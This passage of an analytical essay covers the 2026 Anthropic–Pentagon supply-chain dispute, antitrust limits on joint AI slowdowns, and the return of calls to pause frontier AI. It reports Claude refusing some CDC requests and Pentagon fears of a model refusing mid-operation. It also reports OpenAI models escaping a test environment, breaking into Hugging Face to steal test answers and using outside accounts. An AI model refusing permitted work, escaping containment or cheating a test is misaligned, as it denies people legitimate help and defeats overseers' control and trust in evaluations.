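Milder options were feasible. Rosen mentions ending the contract or inviting new bids, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Congress had tried to make officials consider such alternatives by requiring, in both statutes, a written finding that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". Hegseth made that finding, but Lin saw nothing in the record about which measures he had considered. A legal duty to consider alternatives may therefore lead officials only to state that they have done so.

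### Who may limit military use

The Pentagon holds that officials who answer to the public should decide how the armed forces use a lawful tool. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, the only group to file a brief supporting the government in the appeal, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he argues that a company embedded in military systems cannot keep "a private veto over lawful operations" (AFPI).

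The Pentagon also worried that Claude might refuse a task in the middle of an operation. Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, although the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), an Anthropic executive later asked a contractor about Claude's use in an overseas operation, which media reports identified as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

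Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, made the most serious complaint. He said Anthropic had offered to make exceptions to its two limits, but only if officials called the company in real time to ask. A commander could reasonably reject that arrangement even if Anthropic always said yes.

Anthropic's principle is that a supplier may refuse to sell its product for certain uses, while leaving decisions about particular operations to the military. Amodei said that his exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas", according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to control autonomous weapons, a technical judgement that better models could overturn. His objection to mass surveillance was also partly technical, but he argued too that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance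 that existing law was not written to address. Better models would make that problem worse. Anthropic also told the court that dropping the limits would "contradict our deeply held values", so evidence about reliability alone might not have settled the matter.

Each principle has a weakness. The Pentagon's depends on the law being clear and reasonably complete, but Rosen points out that the main rule requiring tests of autonomous weapons is an internal Pentagon directive, not a statute. The department could relax the rule and then demand any use that the relaxed rule allowed. Anthropic's principle lets a company influence public decisions on the basis of values it can revise without a vote, as it revised its promise to pause.

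The two principles can coexist in practice, because Anthropic could refuse to sell and the Pentagon could buy from someone else. The court case was mostly about what the government could do to a company that had refused.

### OpenAI's agreement

The Pentagon was finalising a deal with OpenAI as it moved against Anthropic. OpenAI accepted the clause on lawful purposes and negotiated safeguards. Rosen says these reportedly restrict mass domestic surveillance and forbid using its models to direct fully autonomous weapons. The models would run only in the cloud, and OpenAI engineers with security clearances would work inside the Pentagon.

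In July, OpenAI published principles covering this work that rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and "high-stakes automated decisions", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Pentagon had punished Anthropic for similar limits. The companies differ more over who makes the final decision. OpenAI describes its role as helping to "inform those decisions, not make them alone".

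The contract is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whose judgment prevails if Pentagon lawyers consider a use lawful but OpenAI considers it forbidden. If OpenAI's does, the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI roughly what it had refused from another supplier. Otherwise, the ban adds little to existing law. Amodei took the harsher view in an internal memo, calling the agreed protections "safety theater", though OpenAI was a competitor that had just won the business his company was losing.

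### Two designations, two rulings

Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts, and won in one and lost in the other.

| | Judge Lin, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252, on defence procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
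| Must the supplier have a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

The different wording explains much of the conflict. Writing for the majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a risk, because Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude. Under the majority's reading, training a model to refuse tasks counts as manipulating it, even if the developer means well. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the other statute, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

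The courts disagreed about the government's motive, and the wording of the statutes cannot explain why. Lin noted that Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years without trouble, and that the Pentagon first raised the designation after the dispute became public. Officials also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. On 4 March, just after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

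The majority in Washington drew the opposite conclusion from the same period. In the passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Katsas observed that although Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, the Pentagon kept expanding the relationship and acted only when Anthropic rejected the clause.

Both sets of facts fit a mixed motive, in which the government dropped Anthropic as a supplier because of its refusal and made the penalty harsher because of the publicity. In that case, it mattered a good deal which side had the burden of proof. Lin required the government to show that it would have acted even without Anthropic's public statements, whereas the D.C. Circuit required Anthropic to prove that its statements were the cause.

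Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant subversive or deceptive interference, not the open enforcement of a contract. Lawyers who advise government suppliers share her concern about the ruling's reach. Under the majority's reading, a software company could be a supply-chain risk because it can cut off non-paying customers, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) whether the same would apply to a logistics contractor that refuses to send staff into a war zone without enough protection.

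The majority did not decide whether Claude should control weapons. Katsas wrote that the President and the Secretary of War must weigh the danger of a model shutting down during an operation against the danger of one picking the wrong target.

Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests rarely succeed, but Morse expects this one to, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

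The Pentagon has not softened its position. On 20 November, Michael said on television that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply-chain risk and that the company's terms forbade weapons development (Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). But RedState, which is sympathetic to the administration, reports that Anthropic permitted weapons development.

Other parts of the government have kept working with Anthropic. In April the company briefed senior officials on Mythos, its model for finding software vulnerabilities, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using it. By December, approved cybersecurity teams across the US public sector could use a newer version through a government cloud service, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). Participants in an earlier pilot had reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in four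 months. Self-interest explains the agencies' behavior better than any shared view of Anthropic as a danger, since they worked with the company where they needed its product.

### What other suppliers could learn

The penalty's effects went well beyond Pentagon contracts. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about associating with it, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the measures together could cost it billions of dollars in 2026. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the measures would "chill open deliberation" about the technology's risks.

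Contractors may also go further than the law requires. The rule bans Anthropic's products only "as part of the performance of" a federal contract, but it is unclear whether that includes products such as accounting software that runs on Claude. The National Law Review expects some contractors to remove Anthropic's products entirely to be safe.

Even so, the dispute has not ended support for limits on military AI. OpenAI published its own list of forbidden uses four months after the designations, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Investors also continued to back Anthropic, whose valuation had reportedly passed $900 billion by the time of the September ruling. Other suppliers may have concluded only that they should accept the Pentagon's clause and quietly negotiate limits within it.

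The draft contracts that AI companies send to the Pentagon would show whether limits have only become harder to keep or companies are ceasing to consider them. In the first case, companies would still propose limits but trade them away in negotiation. In the second, they would stop putting limits in first drafts, before any official had objected. That would be much harder to reverse, because a court can strike down a penalty but cannot order companies to ask for limits.

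### Competition law and a joint slowdown

Anthropic could set its limits on military use without its competitors' agreement, but a joint slowdown requires one, and such agreements are suspect under US competition law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or cut output, without considering their benefits. For most others, courts weigh the benefits against the harm to competition.

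A unilateral pause involves no agreement, so the ban on agreements does not apply to it. But if four companies promised one another not to train larger models before the summer, a court might well treat that as an agreement to cut output. A conditional pause is therefore legally riskier than a unilateral one, though easier to defend strategically.

Safety is not a reliable defence in antitrust cases. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was harmful, saying this was a question for Congress. There is good reason for this strictness, because competitors can also cooperate to hold safety back. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the large American carmakers of agreeing to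 delay pollution-control equipment. The carmakers settled without admitting it.

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The subscribers have to prove that the companies agreed, and executives can say similar things in public without having agreed to anything. The law also generally protects competitors who jointly ask the government for a rule, even one that would restrict competition. Even a weak case can be expensive, though. The companies may have to hand over internal messages, and private plaintiffs who win antitrust cases can collect three times their losses.

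Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, whereas Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Both could be right about different activities. Two companies that share a method for detecting sabotage by a model are not limiting what either sells. Agreeing on when each will start its next training run would be much closer to the conduct that antitrust law forbids.

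Antitrust specialists seem wary of a formal exemption. In *AI & Antitrust*, which the US Chamber of Commerce published in November, most of the experts who answered its question opposed one but welcomed guidance from regulators. A business lobby chose these experts, so their answers may not represent the whole profession. Guidance would also leave companies open to private lawsuits. The Justice Department can tell companies that it does not intend to sue them over a proposed agreement, but their customers, who brought the September case, still could.

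Congress could close the gap with a statute. In 1984 it gave joint research partial antitrust protection by telling courts to weigh the benefits of research ventures and limiting the damages for those that register. The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, also protects some voluntary agreements that companies make at the government's request. An agreement to slow down would be an awkward fit for that protection, because Congress designed it for emergencies and for expanding supply.

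Antitrust law therefore explains quite well why AI companies ask the government to slow everyone down instead of arranging it among themselves. But an executive who cites it as the reason for not pausing has not explained why the company declines to pause alone.

### Restraints that governments keep for themselves

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing unspecified national security concerns, according to Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Officials who oppose a general slowdown considered this restraint on deployment admissible.

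The Commerce Department probably had the legal means to issue the order. It administers US export controls, under which giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it. But the law does not explain why the order distinguished people by nationality, since a model that is too dangerous to release is also dangerous when Americans use it. One explanation is interest, as officials may have feared that foreign hackers would use the models against American networks. The other is the shared assumption that AI is a race, in which restraint is acceptable as long as the burden falls on rivals. The order also cut off citizens of allied countries, which is hard to explain by a specific fear of hostile hackers, but a hurried precaution could have had the same effect. Unless the department gives its reasons, outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

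The US government was less demanding about safety tests that would apply to everyone. Under an executive order of 2 June, the National Security Agency tests advanced models, but Broadband Breakfast describes the testing as voluntary.

Proposals in Congress differ over how much restraint the government should be able to impose. The bill from Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders would ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Anthropic circulated a much milder draft, which Politico published in October. The draft would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also override some state laws, although Anthropic later said this wording was "not precise enough" and would be rewritten. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main AI bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked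 AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

The standard of proof would largely determine whether officials could use the power to block models that Anthropic's draft would give them. If a developer's own tests are ambiguous, as Anthropic's were for biological knowledge, officials would struggle to prove in court that a model is about to cause a catastrophe, so they could seldom block one even though the law allowed it.

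A demanding standard has a legitimate legal basis, since a government that can halt a product without evidence can also punish its critics, as Lin found this government had done. Anthropic's commercial interest is an equally plausible explanation for the standard, because the company sells the models that such a law would block. In the procurement case, by contrast, the D.C. Circuit let the Pentagon exclude Anthropic for restricting its model too much, without proof of bad intent or of any failed operation. Blocking a model from the whole market is more drastic than refusing to buy it, which justifies some of the difference in what officials must prove.

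The European Union has kept the broadest power. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. Shared assumptions and interest help to explain why European legislators wanted this power. EU product rules commonly expect manufacturers to show that their goods are safe before selling them, so withdrawing a product from sale is an ordinary option for European officials. Restricting a leading model would also harm Europe less than the United States, because American companies make most of the leading models sold in Europe.

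Europe left its governments more freedom. The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it could not have settled a dispute like the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon. It also exempts some research and testing before a model goes on sale. Some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the tests in which AI agents from Anthropic and OpenAI broke into outside systems.

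Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month. If it finds a breach, it may soon have to choose between a fine and a restriction on sales. A fine would be the easier choice, because customers would keep their models. But a company that expects to earn far more than 3% of its turnover by moving quickly might treat the fine as a price, as the parents in Haifa did. It could not avoid a restriction on sales by paying, though it could continue training elsewhere.

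## How a pause returned to the agenda between 2023 and 2026

An option that a company or government has excluded can return to consideration when people start to raise it or when the norm or belief that ruled it out weakens. In March 2023, the people asking for a pause in AI development mostly worked outside the leading AI companies. By December 2026, the chief scientists of several of those companies had asked for a way to slow down together, and OpenAI and Anthropic had each delayed some of their training. A long pause by one company, regardless of what its rivals did, remained out of favour.

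### Beliefs, policies and daily practice

Kerry Longhurst, who studied German security policy after reunification, distinguished three levels of strategic culture: deep beliefs about the role of force, which change slowest; doctrines and institutions, which change faster; and day-to-day decisions, which change fastest. In an AI company, the corresponding levels might be the belief that it has to build powerful AI because others will, its published safety framework, and staff's daily decisions about training runs.

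On this model, a shock should usually change practice first, then policy, and core beliefs last, if at all. This order is not certain. An essay on strategic culture in *From the Archives* (2026) warns that a culture can "change drastically under the impact of traumatic strategic shock". The model also describes only the speed of change, not who starts it. With AI, outsiders first raised the idea of a pause, and employees and executives later made a version of it respectable.

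### Two requests from outside the companies

The first request for a pause came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on threats to human existence. Its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be "public and verifiable" and to include "all key actors", and governments were to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange one quickly. The institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the pause would not affect other AI research or products already on the market.

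More than 31,000 people signed the letter, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Few of the prominent signatories came from leading labs, although The Decoder noted three researchers from DeepMind, Google's AI company. The Future of Life Institute later conceded in *Anthropic warns of AI self-improvement risks, considers a pause* (2026) that the letter "was not heeded".

The companies were already familiar with the idea of coordinated restraint in 2023, and OpenAI had discussed a collective limit as a future possibility. The letter quoted OpenAI's statement that "at some point" the most advanced developers might need to agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power used for new models, and added, "That point is now."

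According to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), the Future of Life Institute published its second request on 22 October 2025, this time with no end date. The statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely and controllably, and strong public support. Signatories ranged from Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, to Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. The institute said they included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

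The proposed prohibition would have allowed more than the six-month pause, though it sounds more drastic. A lab could support it and still train a model larger than GPT-4, as long as the model fell short of superintelligence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes him and reports a poll that the Institute released with the statement, in which 64% of Americans wanted superintelligence to wait for scientific agreement that it was safe and controllable. Campaigners' polls deserve some caution, but the result suggests that restraint seemed less unusual to the public than to the people making decisions about AI.

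### Anthropic asks for an option

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and the company's co-founder Jack Clark. It argued that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors, could come sooner than most institutions were prepared for. In May, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase, compared with a few per cent before February 2025.

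The essay's evidence on research was more striking. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. In another experiment, Claude agents designed their own tests of whether a weak model could supervise a stronger one. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best expected results in about a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours of work. However, people chose the problem and the scoring, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

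Anthropic worried that small faults in today's models could grow as each model built the next. It wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", and promised to help develop ways for labs to check that others had stopped. If such checks existed, Anthropic wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

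This pause would be conditional on several well-resourced labs in several countries stopping on the same terms. They would also have to agree in advance what would trigger the pause, what would lift it and who would judge. Anthropic acknowledged that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. It added that a lab could pause alone immediately, but that this "accomplishes much less" because it would change which company was in front without starting the wider deliberation that was missing.

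Anthropic had withdrawn its own commitment to pause less than four months before the essay. That withdrawal is consistent with proposing a mechanism for the whole industry if the company believed that only collective restraint would work. According to Axios, Anthropic was the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. Some coverage, such as Nolan's (2026) *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, described the company as urging an industry-wide pause, when it had asked for the means to carry one out.

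### OpenAI stops some of its training

Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that on July 20, 2026, OpenAI said it had paused an unreleased model that escaped its isolated test environment and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site. The next day, OpenAI (2026) disclosed a more serious incident, in which its models reached the open internet during an internal test of hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the test's answers. A week later, OpenAI added that the models had also used accounts on four other services.

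OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that immediately after the incident, the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. Staff then decided workload by workload what could resume. For two weeks, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, on the latest models it planned to release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer.

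On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, an upcoming model that had played no part in the break-in (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026)). The company's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, required it to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

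These events fit Longhurst's model only in part. Practice changed within days, and OpenAI said on 18 August that it would revise the framework to match. But a standing policy from 2023 had also contributed to the restraint, because without it there would have been no agreed response to the finding about Astra. The company's core belief that it should keep building more capable models seems not to have changed. On 28 August it restarted the large run, and four days later OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra met the critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release.

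*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused any of its development over safety. The pause was unilateral and disruptive enough to take seriously. OpenAI described "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that its new monitoring would use about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. But the pause was much easier to accept than the one the 2023 letter had requested, because a company can take that kind of pause without giving up its place at the frontier. Smaller training runs and product work continued, and OpenAI itself decided what had to be fixed and when the repairs were sufficient.

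### The employees' letter

On 28 July, between the disclosure and the announcement about Astra, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called Pacing the Frontier. They warned that AI progress might accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that society might need "the option to buy time". They asked Washington to back international work on the technology and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" of AI research done by AI. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the statement.

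*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the signatory list made on the first day, has 1,134 names, including 533 people who worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* (thezvi) includes an estimate that signatories soon made up about 10% of Anthropic's staff, but only 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language.

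Support from insiders matters because colleagues cannot easily dismiss them as ignorant of the technology or hostile to it. It also reveals opinions that people had kept to themselves. The economist Timur Kuran argued in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) that people often hide views they believe to be unpopular, so a group can underestimate how many of its members share one. When respected members speak up, others find it safer to follow. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, seems to have had something similar in mind when he said the letter's main value was in building shared awareness of the need to coordinate. In the two-lab game, a lab may race simply because it doubts that its rival has even thought of a conditional pause. After 28 July, none of the four largest employers on the list could reasonably doubt that the others had thought of one.

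Almost a quarter of the first day's signatories, 267 people, signed anonymously. Some may still not have felt entirely safe signing, while others may have wanted privacy. Those who gave their names did not all want the same thing. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

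The letter's wording was broad enough to accommodate all of them. thezvi points out that it separated preparing to act from acting, replaced "pause" with "pacing", and did not name the worst dangers. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superintelligence as likely to kill everyone, called this soft-pedalling. He argued that if engineers disagreed about a bridge as badly as experts disagree about AI, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would begin by praising the better commutes it might bring. thezvi agrees with much of this but thinks a blunter letter would have attracted fewer signatures and less support from the labs. Both are probably right. The compromise left some people far from satisfied, including Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who signed the letter and resigned six weeks later, on 8 September, over the race with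 OpenAI.

### From tools to an agreement

State legislators soon used the employees' vocabulary to make a stronger demand. On 3 September, five sponsors of AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California called on the frontier labs to establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. The labs would negotiate it together, and third parties could verify it independently. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) said that the framework should not replace government action, but that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. Their statement did not mention antitrust law, which makes such an agreement between competitors risky.

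The table compares the five texts.

| Text | What it asks for | When | Who would have to act | When restraint would end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | A pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Immediately | All AI labs, or governments if the labs failed to arrange it | After at least six months |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | A prohibition on developing superintelligence | Immediately | Not specified | After scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
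| *When AI builds itself*, June 2026 | An option to slow down or pause | When other leading labs verifiably do the same | Labs in several countries | To be agreed |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | Tools for controlling the pace | Tools as soon as possible, with no date for using them | The US government and international partners | Not specified |
| State legislators, September 2026 | A jointly negotiated pacing framework | Immediately | Frontier labs | Once progress on safety has demonstrably overtaken the race |

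The request that gained the most support inside the companies would also restrain them least in the short term. Supporters could reply that a verified pause is impossible without the tools, so the letter asked for the necessary first step. The legislators' statement lends some support to this reply, since they took up the idea of pacing within six weeks and asked for an immediate agreement. Later in September, world leaders at the United Nations also called for pacing and coordination, and a group of heads of state issued "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". The Future of Life Institute welcomed these calls but said that the urgency required practical solutions.

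None of the five texts calls for one company to stop while the others carry on. Even the 2023 letter, which no company helped soften, called for a pause by all key actors. A lasting unilateral pause was therefore missing from both the campaigners' requests and the companies' plans. Companies did choose short unilateral delays. OpenAI took its two weeks in the summer, and Anthropic announced its six-week delay on 30 November. The five texts do not discuss the wide range of options between those delays and a permanent halt, such as a company stopping for six months to work on safety.

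Anthropic's changes came in a different order from OpenAI's. It first removed the pause from its policy, then asked for a collective option, and finally delayed its own training. Longhurst's model fits a company reacting to an accident better than one that revised its strategy over most of a year.

### Objections to a coordinated pause

The Internet Governance Project, a research group, doubts that a global pause could work. It argues that every government and computer firm would have to comply, but rival states do not trust one another and would not want foreigners to inspect their best software and hardware. Even if inspectors caught a cheat, nobody could force a powerful government to comply. When the group earlier tried to promote a neutral international body to identify the sources of cyberattacks, it learned that getting rivals to commit was harder than knowing what to do. A pause that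 worked would require systematic surveillance of computing worldwide.

The objection about enforcement is weaker than it looks, because the threat of a renewed race can deter cheating if detection comes in time, as in the two-lab game. A pause on the largest training runs also would not need to cover every firm. A comment in thezvi's post suggests that the United States and China would be enough to begin with. The difficulty of getting rivals to commit is a stronger objection, especially since neither government had endorsed a joint pause.

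Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), published in Shanghai on 17 June, adds that developers would produce several new generations of models while diplomats were still negotiating. This is a problem for a treaty that names particular models, but also a reason to develop the tools early, as the employees asked six weeks later. The paper also calls it contradictory that Anthropic released two powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, five days after its essay. But Anthropic had asked for the option to pause, not an immediate halt by everyone, and had made its own participation conditional, so the release shows only that it was not volunteering to pause first.

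Some critics think the companies do not need the option they asked for. "It is their company. They could just stop," wrote Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, in response to the employees' letter (The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). OpenAI's pause showed he was right that a company can stop. The companies reply that one lab's absence would not slow the others. That is plausible for a long stop, but it is little help in judging how many short stops they could make without falling too far behind.

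The Internet Governance Project also fears that talk of catastrophic AI encourages the US government to treat AI as a weapon, as it once treated encryption. The Commerce Department issued its order against foreign access to Anthropic's newest models on 12 June, eight days after the essay appeared. The Fudan researchers suggested, with some irony, that officials might have read the essay and decided to act. The timing does not show that they did, but people who want a government to have the power to slow AI cannot be sure how it will use that power.

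### Danger, norms or share offerings

The simplest explanation for the pause's return is that the models became more dangerous. This explanation concerns model capability rather than the companies' material means. It explains well why OpenAI stopped the kinds of work that had gone wrong, added protections and resumed. It also explains why insiders who had not backed a pause in 2023 worried about automated research in 2026, when they could see AI taking over parts of their own jobs.

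Some experts found Anthropic's evidence unconvincing. The Fudan analysis reports that the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who had signed the 2023 letter, called the essay a "bait and switch" because it used faster programming under human supervision as evidence of something quite different. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, thought the figures showed a helpful tool rather than "a great leap" (Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). Their doubts look weaker since November, when Anthropic said it expected AI to double the pace of progress. But greater danger justifies more restraint of some kind, and cannot by itself explain why the companies preferred tools for later use to an immediate pause.

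A change of norms would explain why so many employees felt able to sign, and why Altman's position appeared to move. He had earlier called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing", but by the end of July he was telling reporters that pacing AI was "in everyone's interest". Yet when OpenAI endorsed the employees' letter, it said that the world would need to slow down "at some point in the future", much as it had said before the 2023 letter. The change seems to be in who could say this publicly and how urgently. There is little sign of a new norm that a responsible company must stop when it cannot show that its next model is safe, and Anthropic had abandoned a written version of that norm in February.

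The third explanation is commercial. Anthropic confidentially filed for a public share offering on 1 June, a week after a funding round valued it at $965 billion, and published its essay on 4 June. The Fudan researchers argue that a reputation for safety makes Anthropic stand out to investors, and that the internal figures it used to warn of danger also served to advertise its technical lead. They add that Amodei had not signed the 2023 letter. David Sacks, the White House's former AI lead, accused Anthropic of seeking government intervention to protect its position, and other critics say that a pause would keep new competitors out. Giansiracusa doubted that the essay was "a genuine call to slow down". Anthropic did not answer Scientific American's questions about how a slowdown would work or whether it had overstated what its systems could do.

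The timing is suggestive, but Amodei's missing signature is poor evidence, because the 2023 letter demanded an immediate pause and the 2026 essay did not. Someone could reject the first and support the second without changing his mind. Share offerings also cannot explain why 253 people from Google and Meta signed the employees' letter on its first day, because both companies had been public for years. Those companies could still gain from rules that kept smaller rivals out, although Meta's leadership was not united behind the idea. On the day its chief scientist signed, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival labs' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

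Commercial interest more convincingly explains what the companies left out. A company that says it expects to pause if every serious competitor verifiably does so commits itself to almost nothing until verification is possible, whereas a company that promises to stop alone could lose its lead. But if Anthropic had wanted only to impress investors before its offering, its interest in restraint should have faded once the shares were sold. Instead, Amodei announced the six-week delay 11 days after the shares began trading on 19 November. The delay is modest evidence of sincerity, because it was partial and short enough for Anthropic to stay at the frontier, but it is better evidence than anything the company wrote in June.

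## How researchers map the limits of what is considered

A decision such as Anthropic's six-week delay shows only the chosen option. To find out which options people never raised, and which they raised and ruled out, researchers code documents, run surveys and simulated crises, interview insiders and, when they can get access, watch them at work.

### Reading texts for a ranking

Many scholars used to believe that Confucian teaching made China unusually reluctant to fight. Alastair Iain Johnston tested this against the record of the Ming dynasty (1368–1644). His *Cultural Realism* (1995) reports the full study, and his chapter in *The Culture of National Security* (1996) explains the method and extends it to Mao Zedong.

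Johnston's definition of a strategic culture requires a ranking of strategies, in this case attack, static defence and accommodation (such as a peace treaty). A list of options is not enough, because two countries can recognise the same options and prefer different ones. If the ranking changed from one text to the next, he would conclude that no single strategic culture existed.

A researcher who is free to pick any document can find evidence for almost any culture, so Johnston used an existing collection, the Seven Military Classics. These texts, which include Sunzi's *Art of War*, were the basis of Chinese military examinations from 1083. He used cognitive mapping, which breaks a text into claims about cause and effect. Arrows on the map link each action to the result the writer expects, and that result to a goal such as the security of the state. Johnston also looked for metaphors and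 stock phrases that present some kinds of conduct as natural or proper.

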